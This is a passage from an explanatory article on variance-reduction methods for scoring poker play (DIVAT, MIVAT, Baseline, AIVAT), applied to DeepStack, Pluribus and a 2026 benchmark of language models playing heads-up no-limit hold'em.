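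The proof applies only to the total for a whole hand, however. Billings and Kan also break scores down by betting round, and the score for each round does depend on the baseline. In a 2003 match, the professional Gautam Rao, who played as "thecount", scored −0.080 small bets per hand before the public cards were dealt and +0.074 in the next round. Billings and Kan conclude that Rao folded too many hands in the first round. They may be right, but they also note that a player who folds weak hands early will have stronger ones later, which could account for some of the gain in the next round.

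They measured DIVAT's effect on the noise in five matches:

| Match | Standard deviation, winnings | Standard deviation, DIVAT | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that always calls against one that always raises | 6.86 | 2.93 | 5.5 |
| PsOpti4 against itself | 4.69 | 1.86 | 6.3 |
| PsOpti4 against PsOpti6 | 4.75 | 1.93 | 6.1 |
| Rao against PsOpti1 | 5.76 | 2.11 | 7.5 |
| Vexbot against PsOpti4 | 5.61 | 2.70 | 4.3 |

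The standard deviations are in small bets per hand. Kan estimates that with ordinary winnings, it can take a million hands to separate two players who differ by 0.01 small bets per hand. A variance ratio of 6 would reduce this to about 170,000 hands, which is still far too many for a human to play.

A larger gap between players takes fewer hands to detect. Zinkevich and colleagues had an expert play a fixed policy known to beat one of the Alberta programs. After 500 hands, a test on the expert's winnings could not rule out that the expert was breaking even or losing (p = 0.23). The same test on the DIVAT scores gave a p-value below 0.0001.

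Rao's match against PsOpti1 was much closer. Over 7,030 hands, Rao won 0.048 small bets per hand, but the DIVAT score was 0.011. Given the standard deviation in the table, its 95% margin of error is ±0.049, so even the adjusted score does not show who played better. Billings and Kan also see signs in the scores that Rao learned to exploit the program during the match. This fits Rao's comments afterwards, but it is speculative because so much noise remains in the scores.

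They also compared DIVAT with duplicate play, using the match between PsOpti4 and PsOpti6. By their calculation, detecting the gap between the two programs with 95% confidence would take about 7,260 hands with raw winnings and 1,200 with DIVAT. Duplicate play would take 870 mirrored pairs, or 450 if combined with DIVAT. Since each pair takes two hands to play, duplicate play alone needs 1,740 hands, more than DIVAT alone, and the combination needs 900. The gains overlap because both methods correct for the luck of the private cards.

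DIVAT needs a record of both players' cards, including any they folded. Billings and Kan could use it on Rao's match because the match took place on the university's own server. Their thresholds also apply only to two-player limit hold'em, so another form of poker would need a new baseline and new tuning by experts.

### MIVAT: learning the values from past games

In 2009, White and Bowling, in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, computed the value function from past games instead of relying on an expert. Any fixed value function gives an unbiased score, so they could choose the one that produced the least variance in those games. They called their method MIVAT, the Informed Value Assessment Tool.

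They begin with a list of features, which are numbers that describe the state of a hand. One feature is the player's chance of winning if nobody folds, multiplied by the size of the pot. The value of a position is a weighted sum of its features:

V(h) = θ₁φ₁(h) + θ₂φ₂(h) + …

where each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. White and Bowling define V directly only for positions just after a chance event. The value before the event is always the average over what could follow, so no choice of weights can introduce the bias that Zare warned about.

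For each past hand, they add up how much luck changed each feature:

A = Σ [φ(h, e) − average of φ over all possible events]

where A and φ are now lists with one entry per feature. The luck-adjusted score is v − θ·A, meaning that the evaluator multiplies each entry of A by its weight and subtracts the total from the outcome. The weights that minimise the variance in the past hands are

θ = Cov(A)⁻¹ · Cov(A, v)

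Here Cov(A) is the table of variances and covariances among the entries of A, and Cov(A, v) lists their covariances with the outcome. With a single feature, this formula reduces to the earlier one for the best constant c. MIVAT is therefore a set of control variates, one for each feature, and an evaluator can calculate the best weights in one step.

White and Bowling fitted the weights on one set of hands and measured the variance on another. Using the same hands for both would have made the method look better than it is. In the two-player games, they used 450,000 hands for fitting and 50,000 for testing.

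| Game | Reduction in standard deviation | Hands still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player limit, a program against humans | 62% | 15% |
| Two-player no-limit, programs | 23% | 59% |
| Six-player limit, programs | 18% | 67% |

The 62% reduction comes from a version that included DIVAT's value as a feature. Without that feature, the reduction was 58%, compared with 61% for DIVAT alone. A few simple features and a large number of old hands therefore nearly matched the experts' design, and combining this approach with DIVAT improved only slightly on DIVAT alone.

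MIVAT's main advance was in the other two games, which had no such estimator before, though the gains there are much smaller. In no-limit hold'em, a reduction of 23% would cut the 259,000 hands in the earlier example to about 152,000. White and Bowling suggest that the features were too crude, since they described the cards in more detail than the betting. In the six-player game, the features also left out the chance of winning, which required too much computation. An evaluator who uses MIVAT no longer has to write down the values, but still has to know which features matter.

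The best weights also depend on who is playing. White and Bowling fitted one set to games between programs and another to games between a program and humans. Each set worked better on the kind of game it was fitted to. On the games with humans, the weights from the program games left a standard deviation of 2.25 small bets, compared with 2.17 for the weights fitted to games with humans. Using the wrong set makes the score somewhat less precise but does not bias it.

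They also suggest applying the method to simulators whose rules are too complicated to write out as a game, such as those for robot football. An evaluator could treat every call to the simulator's random number generator as a chance event and compare the features before and after it.

### The Baseline method: another player with the same cards

Davidson and colleagues removed the need for features in 2013. Their Baseline method requires a program that can play the game and a way to give it the same cards. For every hand in a match, the evaluator has this control program play against itself with those cards, and notes how much it wins in the evaluated agent's seat. If this amount is w, the luck-adjusted score is

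v − c · w

Suppose an agent loses 20 big blinds with a pair of kings because the opponent has aces. If the control program also loses 20 with the kings when it plays both sides, most of the loss was probably luck. If it loses only 8, the agent may have played the hand badly.

The evaluator knows that the average of w is zero by symmetry. The control program plays both sides, so whatever it wins in one seat it loses in the other. If the evaluated agent is equally likely to have either seat, the wins and losses cancel on average. Davidson also requires the control result to depend only on the cards, not on how the evaluated players played them.

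The evaluator still has to choose c. Davidson and colleagues estimated the best value from the same hands they were scoring, which introduces a small bias. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, so it hardly matters in a long match. In the later thesis, Davidson set aside 10% of the hands to choose c.

Poker programs make random choices, so a single game of self-play would add its own noise. Davidson and colleagues therefore averaged 50 plays of each hand. This takes little computing time if the control program is fast. When many pairs of players receive the same cards, as in the computer poker competition, the evaluator can reuse the control results for all of them.

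Baseline also requires less of its program than DIVAT does, because the control program always plays the hand itself from the beginning. To use a policy in DIVAT, an evaluator has to know how the policy would continue from any situation that the real players reach, including situations it would never have entered.

But subtracting one result for the whole hand removes less luck than correcting card by card. Billings and Kan had tried something similar, subtracting the result the hand would have had if both players had followed the DIVAT baseline throughout. In PsOpti4's match against itself, this gave a standard deviation of 2.83 small bets, compared with 1.86 for DIVAT and 4.69 for raw winnings. As in duplicate play, the cards match less well once the control program and the real players make different choices.

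In the 2011 competition's three-player limit game, Baseline reduced the standard error for all nine programs, by 22% to 50%, whereas full duplicate scoring increased it for five of them. In two-player no-limit, Baseline did slightly worse than duplicate play. The best of three control programs gave reductions of 1% to 19%, with a median of 7%.

Davidson's results for the 2013 competition suggest that the choice of control program matters. In two-player limit, Baseline reduced the standard error by an average of 50% across all matches, but by 65% in matches between the best programs. In two-player no-limit, the corresponding averages were 14% and 20%. The control programs were of competition standard, so their results were probably most similar to those of the strongest players.

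Baseline can also score the two professionals separately instead of as a team. In the match where one broke even and the other lost 1.6 big blinds per hand, it reduced their margins of error by 18% and 19%. The losing player's margin fell from ±1.34 to about ±1.09, but the other player's result was still far too noisy to interpret.

For games without a competent program, Davidson proposes using records of other players. The evaluator looks up past hands with similar cards and uses their average result as the control. Like MIVAT, this method relies on past games and a description of the cards, but the values need not be a weighted sum of features.

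Davidson and colleagues also tried Baseline outside poker, in a simulated market where eight programs bid for advertising space. Each program received a random product specialisation, which gave it an advantage with some customers. They repeated the same assignments with a control program in every position, using three different controls in turn, and subtracted the average profit from each score so that the scores added up to zero. Over 100 matches, one control reduced the standard error for one program by 53%, but all three controls reduced it by less than 1% for another program. The simulation was slow, so they ran each control only once, and noise in the control results may have hidden some of the benefit.

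## AIVAT: correcting for known policies as well as cards, 2008 to 2019

Correcting for the cards does not remove the luck in a player's own random choices, such as bluffing just when the opponent was going to fold.

A small game shows how much of this luck an evaluator can remove. Ann and Ben each put in one chip. Ben always has a king, and Ann receives an ace or a queen with equal probability. Ann can then bet one more chip or check. If Ann checks, the higher card wins. If Ann bets, Ben can call or fold. Ann's policy is to bet with every ace and a third of her queens, which wins an average of 1/3 of a chip per hand whatever Ben does. The table assumes that Ben calls half the time.

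| Ann's card and the play | Probability | Winnings | Card luck removed | Averaged over Ann's cards | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ace, bet, call | 25% | +2 | +0.83 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Ace, bet, fold | 25% | +1 | −0.17 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Queen, bet, call | 8% | −2 | −0.83 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Queen, bet, fold | 8% | +1 | +2.17 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Queen, check | 33% | −1 | +0.17 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.37 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0 |

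The "card luck removed" column applies the same kind of correction as MIVAT, but with exact values. An ace is worth 1.5 chips to Ann and a queen −0.83, so the evaluator subtracts 1.17 after an ace and adds 1.17 after a queen. About half of the standard deviation remains. The correction treats all queens alike, although Ann does three chips better when her bluff with a queen succeeds than when it is called. The last two columns use the evaluator's knowledge of Ann's policy, which MIVAT ignores.

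### Imaginary observations

Suppose Ann bets with a queen and Ben calls. Ben could not see Ann's card, so he would also have called if Ann had made the same bet with an ace. The evaluator therefore knows how that hand would have gone, although nobody played it. *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling* (Bowling, Johanson and colleagues, 2008) showed how to include such hands in the score. Later papers call them imaginary observations.

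Each imaginary hand needs a weight, because Ann does not bet equally often with both cards. Ann gets an ace and bets with probability 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and gets a queen and bets with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Three bets in four are therefore made with an ace. When Ben calls, the score is

3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1

whichever card Ann actually had.

The evaluator does not need to know how often Ben calls. If Ben calls with probability q, the two hands have probabilities of q/2 and q/6. The ratio between them is still three to one, because q cancels.

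In hold'em, the evaluator can use one played hand to score many hypothetical ones. Once all five public cards are dealt, an evaluator who knows Ben's cards can list 990 possible pairs of private cards for Ann. For each pair, it looks up how likely Ann's policy was to bet as she did, then averages the 990 results, weighted by those probabilities.

Bowling and colleagues applied a similar idea to folding. If Ann called a bet in a situation where her policy sometimes folds, the evaluator knows exactly how much she would have lost by folding and can include that result too.

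They tested both ideas on a million hands of two-player limit hold'em between two Alberta programs, S2298 and PsOpti4, using S2298's known policy. The full DIVAT takes too long to compute for every pair of cards a player might hold, so they combined the ideas with a simplified version whose baseline is that one player bets and the other calls in every remaining round.

| Estimator | Standard deviation, small bets | Variance ratio |
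|---|---|---|
| Winnings | 5.10 | 1 |
| Imaginary folds | 5.13 | 1.0 |
| Imaginary private cards | 4.21 | 1.5 |
| Simplified DIVAT | 2.89 | 3.1 |
| Simplified DIVAT and imaginary cards | 2.15 | 5.7 |
| Simplified DIVAT, imaginary cards and folds | 1.78 | 8.2 |
| Full DIVAT | 1.94 | 7.0 |

Imaginary observations alone help much less than DIVAT, because they don't correct for the luck of the public cards. But combining them with a crude baseline worked slightly better than the experts' careful baseline.

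The method can also evaluate a policy that did not play the recorded hands. The evaluator calculates the numerator from the new policy and the denominator from the policy that played. Bowling and colleagues used S2298's hands to estimate how another program, CFR8, would have done against the same opponent. Ordinary reweighting of the actual results gave a standard deviation of 62.5 small bets, which makes the estimate useless. With imaginary cards and folds and the simplified DIVAT, the standard deviation was 2.5, half that of S2298's own winnings.

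The estimate for the new policy is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the policy that played the hands had some chance of making every play the new policy might make. S2298 did not meet this condition, though the bias in the combined estimate for CFR8 was too small to detect.

### Adding corrections for decisions

After averaging over Ann's cards, the only noise left in the small game comes from Ann's choice to bet or check. The score is +1 if Ann bets and −1 if Ann checks. Ann bets two-thirds of the time, so the expected score before this choice is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3. The correction term is 1/3 − 1 = −2/3 if Ann bets and 1/3 + 1 = +4/3 if Ann checks. Adding it to the score gives 1/3 in both cases.

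Burch and colleagues built AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, which extends MIVAT's correction for cards to the random choices of players whose policies the evaluator knows. A random choice from a known policy is no different from a card dealt from a known deck. AIVAT starts from the average result over the private cards the known player could have held, then adds a correction term for each chance event and for each decision by a player whose policy is known.

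The general formula needs some notation:

- z is the hand as played, and v(z) is its outcome.
- W is the set of complete hands that differ from z only in the private cards of the known players, and that the other players could not have told apart.
- h is a point in a hand where chance or a known player is about to make a choice, and a is one of the possible choices.
- H is a group of such points that look the same to the players whose policies the evaluator does not know, and a* is the choice that followed in the hand as played.
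- r(h) is the probability that chance and the known players make all of their choices leading to h. It leaves out the other players' choices. r(h, a) also includes the choice a, and r(z) covers a complete hand.
- V(h, a) is the value function's estimate of the outcome after choice a.

The base value is the average from the previous section:

base value = Σ r(z′) · v(z′) / Σ r(z′)

where both sums run over every hand z′ in W. For each group H that the hand passed through, the correction term is

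k(H) = [Σₕ Σₐ r(h, a) · V(h, a)] / [Σₕ r(h)] − [Σₕ r(h, a*) · V(h, a*)] / [Σₕ r(h, a*)]

and the result is

luck-adjusted score = base value + Σ k(H)

The first fraction in k(H) is the estimated value before the choice, and the second is the estimated value after it, both averaged over the points in the group. If each group contains only one point and the evaluator knows only the chance law, the formula becomes the earlier one for chance events.

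In the small game, the group for Ann's decision contains two points, one with an ace and one with a queen, and r(h) is 1/2 for each. The evaluator need not correct for the deal of Ann's own card, because the other terms already average over it.

Each correction term has to average over the cards the known player could have held at that point in the game. Burch and colleagues give an example from Leduc hold'em in which the known player has the queen of spades, the opponent has the king of spades, and the public card is the jack of hearts. The known player cannot be holding the jack once it appears, but the correction term for the public card is calculated for the moment before it was dealt, when the known player might have held it. AIVAT includes this possibility, whereas averaging MIVAT scores over the cards that are possible at the end of the hand does not.

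### Why the corrections average zero

The proof uses the same cancellation as imaginary observations. Let q be the probability that the players with unknown policies make all of their choices leading to a group H. These players cannot distinguish the points in H, so q is the same for every point. The true probability of reaching a point h in H is q · r(h), and that of reaching h and seeing the choice a is q · r(h, a).

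A hand passes through H with probability q · Σₕ r(h). The first fraction in k(H) is the same every time this happens, so on average it contributes

q · Σₕ r(h) · [Σₕ Σₐ r(h, a) · V(h, a)] / [Σₕ r(h)] = q · Σₕ Σₐ r(h, a) · V(h, a)

The second fraction depends on which choice follows. A hand passes through H and continues with choice a with probability q · Σₕ r(h, a), which cancels the denominator. Summing over all choices again gives q · Σₕ Σₐ r(h, a) · V(h, a). The two contributions are equal, so k(H) averages to zero whatever values V assigns.

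The base value has the right average for a similar reason. The probability that some hand in W occurs is q · Σ r(z′). Multiplying this by the base value gives q · Σ r(z′) · v(z′), which is what those hands contribute to the expected value.

If the evaluator knows every player's policy and the values are exact, the score is the same for every hand, as it is for Ann. The opponent's choices can still add noise if the opponent's policy is unknown. Suppose Ann bluffed with half of her queens instead of a third. She would then have an ace for two-thirds of her bets. After a bet, a call would be worth 2/3 of a chip to Ann and a fold would be worth 1 chip, so her score would depend on whether Ben called or folded.

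### What the evaluator has to know

AIVAT, like MIVAT, requires the probabilities of chance events and a value function that the evaluator fixes in advance. Without a known policy it is identical to MIVAT, so its entire advantage comes from knowing the policy of at least one player. The evaluator needs that player's whole policy, including how often the player would have made the same bet with other cards. A poker program can usually provide these probabilities, but a human cannot.

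The policy also has to be the one the player actually followed. Suppose Ann bets with every queen, Ben calls every bet, and the evaluator still believes Ann bluffs a third of the time. Ann's true expected value is zero, since she wins two chips with an ace and loses two with a queen, but every hand would score 1/3. Because these wrong scores would all be identical, the standard error would be zero and would not reveal the problem.

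The groups must meet two conditions. First, the players with unknown policies must be equally likely to reach every point in a group, which holds if they have seen the same things and made the same choices. Second, no point may come after another in the same group, so that each hand passes through a group at most once. This is easy in poker because everyone sees the betting. Burch and colleagues put two points in the same group if the betting, the public cards and the opponent's private cards are the same.

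The evaluator therefore needs to know the opponent's cards, including those the opponent folded. To test the earlier methods without folded cards, Bowling and colleagues hid the opponent's cards whenever the opponent folded, as in an ordinary game, and used the plain winnings for those hands in place of DIVAT. This biased S2298's score by 0.081 small bets per hand, or 8.1 BB/100, which is more than a strong professional's advantage. Using imaginary private cards alone produced no detectable bias, although the proof no longer guarantees that there is none.

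The known policy can be that of the evaluated player's opponent. In a two-player game, one player's winnings are the other's losses, so an evaluator can use a program's policy to score a human who plays against it. Evaluators now score language models the same way.

### Tests in Leduc and no-limit hold'em

Burch and colleagues first tested AIVAT on 100,000 hands of Leduc hold'em. They computed an equilibrium policy and took the value function from its games against itself. In one test, the policy played itself again. In the other, which supplied the earlier Leduc example, it played an opponent that called or raised at random, so the values were wrong for that opponent.

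| Estimator | Standard deviation, same policy | Standard deviation, random opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings | 3.513 | 5.761 |
| MIVAT | 2.327 | 4.412 |
| MIVAT and imaginary observations | 1.928 | 4.295 |
| AIVAT, evaluated player's policy known | 0.00643 | 1.437 |
| AIVAT, both policies known | 0.00377 | 1.782 |

The standard deviations are in chips per hand. In self-play, AIVAT removed almost all of the noise even when it used only one player's policy. The variance ratio is about 300,000, so one adjusted hand gives about as precise an estimate as 300,000 unadjusted hands. Burch and colleagues were surprised that one policy was enough. There is a likely reason in the small game, where Ann bluffs just often enough that calling and folding are equally good for Ben. In an equilibrium, a player only randomises between choices that are equally good for them, so the opponent's random choices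 do not change the score once the evaluator has averaged over the known player's cards.

Against the random opponent, the variance ratio was 16. AIVAT's average was within half a percent of the true value, compared with 3% for the plain winnings. Using the opponent's policy as well made the score noisier, probably because the values were based on an opponent playing the equilibrium and so were poor estimates of what the random player's choices were worth. When AIVAT used only the random player's policy, the standard deviation was 2.983, still well below MIVAT's.

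No-limit hold'em is too large to solve in this way, so Burch and colleagues took the values from a much simpler version of the game that ignores most differences between cards. They used a million hands of self-play by a weak program that came from the same simplified game.

| Estimator | Standard deviation, chips | Variance ratio | Hands for ±5 BB/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings | 25.962 | 1 | 259,000 |
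| MIVAT | 21.293 | 1.5 | 174,000 |
| MIVAT and imaginary observations | 16.073 | 2.6 | 99,000 |
| AIVAT | 8.095 | 10.3 | 25,000 |

The last column repeats the calculation from the background example. With the same reduction, the margin of error over Claudico's 80,000 hands would have been roughly ±3 BB/100 instead of ±9, and the match would not have been called a tie.

In a second test the weak program played a much stronger one, and the variance ratio was still 10. The weak program lost 5.0 ± 2.6 BB/100 by raw winnings and 5.5 ± 0.8 by AIVAT. The values could have been much better. Burch and colleagues point out that MIVAT reduced the standard deviation by only 18% with these values, whereas White and Bowling had achieved 23% with values learned from past games.

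### DeepStack, 2016

AIVAT's first important use was in a study of DeepStack, a poker program from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague. Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played it at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands, and 11 did. The 33 players completed 44,852 hands in total, all with stacks of 200 big blinds.

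DeepStack suits AIVAT unusually well. Before each action, it calculates the probability of every possible action for each pair of cards it could be holding, so its whole policy at that point is known. It also has a neural network that estimates the value of each pair, and the evaluators used these estimates as the value function. As in backgammon, using the program's own values does not bias the score.

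Over all the hands, DeepStack won 49.2 ± 22.0 BB/100. Its AIVAT score was 48.6 ± 4.0, so luck made hardly any difference overall. Burch and colleagues report an 85% reduction in standard deviation, which means AIVAT needs 44 times fewer hands. The two margins of error imply a smaller reduction of about 82%, or 30 times fewer hands. Both factors are far above the factor of 10 in the earlier tests, probably because DeepStack's values were much better.

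DeepStack's raw winnings against professionals in no-limit hold'em were more than four standard errors from zero, so its overall victory was statistically significant even without AIVAT. Burch and colleagues nevertheless credit AIVAT with making possible the first such victory by a program. AIVAT mattered much more for the results against individual players. Some of the results for players who completed 3,000 hands are below, given as DeepStack's win rate in BB/100 with 95% margins.

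| Opponent | Raw | AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| Martin Sturc | −51.5 ± 57.5 | +7.0 ± 11.9 |
| Stanislav Voloshin | −6.5 ± 64.8 | +12.6 ± 10.3 |
| Phil Laak | +77.4 ± 67.7 | +21.2 ± 14.3 |
| Kaishi Sun | +0.5 ± 72.9 | +36.3 ± 11.6 |
| Dmitry Lesnoy | −8.7 ± 75.3 | +41.1 ± 13.8 |

Sturc, Voloshin and Lesnoy all won chips from DeepStack. After AIVAT's adjustment, DeepStack was ahead of all 11 players who completed their matches, and its lead was statistically significant against everyone except Sturc. Lesnoy's small win became a loss about eight times the size of what a strong professional hopes to win.

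Moravčík and colleagues also used AIVAT to decide which players won the cash prizes of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars. Because the score was unbiased, players could not expect to gain by adapting their play to it.

AIVAT accurately measures how DeepStack did against these professionals, but not how good they were. Many of them seem to have played this form of poker badly, or at least badly against DeepStack. A player who folds every hand loses 75 BB/100. The professionals as a group lost almost two-thirds as much, and those who finished lost an average of 39.4 BB/100.

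Burch and colleagues also describe a set of 28 freezeout matches, in which two players keep playing until one has all the chips. DeepStack won 14 and lost 14, so its estimated probability of winning was 0.5 ± 0.2. For AIVAT, they used a player's share of the chips as the value function, so a player with 60% of the chips is given a 60% chance of winning the match. AIVAT's estimate was 0.59 ± 0.018. To get a margin that small from wins and losses alone, DeepStack would have had to play nearly 3,000 matches.

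### Pluribus, 2019

Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, used a multiplayer version of AIVAT to evaluate Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em. Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. All players started each hand with 100 big blinds.

This time the raw and adjusted results had opposite signs. Brown and Sandholm report an AIVAT score of 47.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25.0. Kim and Sandholm give the raw result as −70, with a standard error of 88. They also tried MIVAT on the published hands, with values fitted by White and Bowling's method. In BB/100, with 95% margins, the results are:

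| Estimator | Pluribus's win rate |
|---|---|
| Winnings | −7.0 ± 17.2 |
| MIVAT | −9.8 ± 16.7 |
| AIVAT | +4.8 ± 4.9 |

Pluribus therefore lost about 700 big blinds over the match, and according to AIVAT it would have won about 480 with average luck. Given the two standard errors, luck would produce a gap this large in either direction roughly one time in six, so the difference is not suspicious.

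MIVAT barely reduced the margin. Kim and Sandholm did not have Pluribus's action probabilities, so they could correct only for the cards. Their values were also much cruder than Pluribus's own, so the comparison does not show how much of AIVAT's advantage came from each difference.

Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test of whether Pluribus was better than the humans and obtained a p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.1 to +9.7 BB/100 and just includes zero. The evidence that Pluribus was winning is therefore reasonably good, but much weaker than the evidence for DeepStack. Kim and Sandholm go too far when they write that AIVAT showed Pluribus to be superhuman. The professionals played 13 more hands than planned, and Brown and Sandholm left out the extra hands. Including those hands would have raised Pluribus's score to 5.1 BB/100.

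Facebook AI's *Pluribus first AI to beat pros in 6 player poker* gives Pluribus's winnings as about $5 per hand if each chip were worth a dollar. With a big blind of 100 chips, this matches the luck-adjusted score of 4.8 BB/100. Before the adjustment, Pluribus had lost about $7 per hand at the same stakes. The adjusted figure is the better guide to how Pluribus would do in another match.

AIVAT could not do the same for the individual professionals. Most hands that a human played hardly involved Pluribus, and the evaluators did not know any of the humans' policies, so they could correct for little besides the cards. Brown and Sandholm instead used a simpler adjustment, which subtracts the expected result given everyone's private cards. The professional who played the most hands (9,121) had an adjusted win rate of 14.2 ± 16.8 BB/100. None of the 13 results was clearly different from zero,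 though the organisers used variance-reduced win rates to set the players' pay, which ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 per hand.

In a second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus, so the evaluators knew the policies of five of the six players. They also replayed every hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted that copy's result from the human's, much like the Baseline method.

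Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson played 5,000 hands each and together lost 3.3 ± 2.9 BB/100. The margin of error is about 60% of that in the first experiment, which had the same number of hands, and this time the two-sided interval excludes zero. Elias lost 4.0 ± 4.3 BB/100 and Ferguson lost 2.5 ± 4.0, which is too close to tell who played better.

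## Luck-adjusted poker scores for language models

Luck adjustment is useful for language models too, because even their long matches are expensive, as GPT-5.4's were. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), a system that helps language models play, cost about $0.07 per hand to run with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.30 with GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 cost is not far below the $0.40 to $1.60 per hand that Pluribus's human opponents earned.

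### GTO Wizard Benchmark

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues opened a public service where any program can play heads-up no-limit hold'em against their program, GTO Wizard AI, and get an AIVAT score. GTO Wizard AI approximates an equilibrium and computes its policy as it plays. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 BB/100 over 150,000 hands.

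Each language model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. At each decision, the model received its own cards, the public cards, the betting so far and the legal actions. It replied with an action and a one- or two-sentence reason. It had no calculator or other tools, and it was told in its instructions that the opponent was trying to approximate an equilibrium.

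| Agent | BB/100, with 95% margin | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 6.0 | $1,041 | 446 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 7.3 | $1,915 | 636 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | $323 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 | $142 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 | $72 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 ± 12.4 | $59 | 206 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 | $612 | 315 |
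| Always folds | −64.6 ± 3.4 | | |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 | $403 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −189.7 ± 29.9 | $3 | 3 |
| Acts at random | −284.9 ± 29.6 | | |

In their main results, Provost and colleagues give GPT-5.3's score as −16 ± 3 and GPT-4's as −136.2 ± 25.6. The first margin is one standard error and the second is a 95% margin, so the two are not comparable. The table above uses 95% margins throughout, calculated from the standard errors in their appendix.

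Every model lost. GPT-5.3 lost about three times as much as a strong professional hopes to win, but GPT-4, released less than three years earlier, lost more than twice as much as a program that always folds. That program posts 75 BB/100 in blinds but loses less than that, presumably because GTO Wizard AI sometimes folds first.

Reasoning seems to matter a great deal. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 ± 13.5 BB/100, which is hardly better than folding every hand. With reasoning on, it took more than seven minutes per hand.

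The order of the best models is uncertain. GPT-5.3 finished 6 BB/100 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, but the 95% margin on that difference is about ±12. Halving GPT-5.3's own margin would take 20,000 hands and cost over $4,000. The test is precise enough to show that GPT-5.3 loses to this opponent and plays much better than GPT-4, but not to separate models that differ by a professional's win rate.

### Whose luck the platform can remove

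Nobody knows a language model's policy in the form AIVAT requires. A model may reason differently each time it faces the same decision, so one reply does not show how often it would bluff. Asking the model 20 times about each of the 1,225 pairs of cards it might hold would take 24,500 calls for one decision.

GTO Wizard AI's policy is available, however, because its owners run the program and can record its probabilities. In the small game from the previous section, Ann corresponds to GTO Wizard AI and Ben to the language model. Ann scored exactly 1/3 of a chip on every hand, so Ben scored −1/3, even though the evaluator did not know Ben's policy.

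Three parts of AIVAT remain available in this situation:

- The evaluator can average the result over all the private cards GTO Wizard AI might have held.
- It can correct for the luck of the deal, including the model's own cards.
- It can correct for GTO Wizard AI's random choices.

Suppose a model bluffs 10 big blinds into a pot of 10 on the last round. It wins the pot if GTO Wizard AI folds and loses the bet if GTO Wizard AI calls. Averaged over the cards GTO Wizard AI might hold, it folds 40% of the time, so the bluff is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2 big blinds. If GTO Wizard AI folds, the model wins 10, which is 12 more than the bluff is worth, and the correction subtracts those 12 as luck. If GTO Wizard AI calls, the model loses 10, which is 8 worse than expected, and the correction adds 8 back. The score is −2 in both cases because the correction removes the luck in the opponent's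 response but keeps the bluff's expected loss.

The figures in Provost and colleagues' appendix show that this is how the platform works. They list four quantities for each agent: its chips won, the result averaged over GTO Wizard AI's cards, the luck of the cards, and the luck in GTO Wizard AI's actions. For all 19 agents, including simple programs such as the one that always folds,

adjusted score = averaged result − luck of the cards − luck in GTO Wizard AI's actions

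to within about 0.2 BB/100. There is no correction for the evaluated agent's own actions. Some examples, in BB/100:

| Agent | Chips won | Averaged over GTO Wizard AI's cards | Luck of the cards | Luck in GTO Wizard AI's actions | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +29.1 | +5.5 | +9.6 | +13.8 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | +5.6 | +7.2 | +18.8 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.3 | −26.3 | −26.0 | −11.4 | +1.4 | −16.0 |
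| GPT-5.4 Mini | −159.1 | −157.8 | −28.1 | −21.9 | −107.9 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both won chips overall. GPT-5.4 won about 1,450 big blinds and would have ranked first by raw winnings, 55 BB/100 ahead of GPT-5.3. Half of the 47 BB/100 adjustment to GPT-5.4's score comes from averaging over GTO Wizard AI's cards, which means GTO Wizard AI often happened to hold weaker cards than its betting suggested.

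Without the model's policy, the evaluator cannot remove the noise from the model's own choices. If a model makes the bad bluff in some hands and gives up the pot in others, its score varies between −2 and 0. Mixing between two equally good actions adds little noise, so most of the remaining noise should come from mistakes the model makes only some of the time.

The simple programs in the benchmark fit this explanation. One program bets its whole stack on every hand, so it plays for a pot of 400 big blinds whenever GTO Wizard AI calls. Its adjusted score still has a standard error of only 2.2 BB/100, because it always makes the same choice and nearly all of its luck comes from the cards and the opponent. The standard error is 15.1 for the program that acts at random, 13.1 for GPT-4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.3.

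### PokerSkill

Li and colleagues used the same platform to test whether expert advice helps language models play better. They think the models already know a lot about poker strategy but often apply the wrong principle. The models also misread their cards. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 got the suits wrong in about 2% of hands, usually by treating two cards of different suits as if they had the same suit.

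PokerSkill therefore uses ordinary code to read the cards. At each decision, the code classifies the model's hand, the public cards and the betting so far. It then selects the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players among the researchers, which covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. It also tracks how much more betting the hand can support, and uses this to draw up a short list of reasonable actions.

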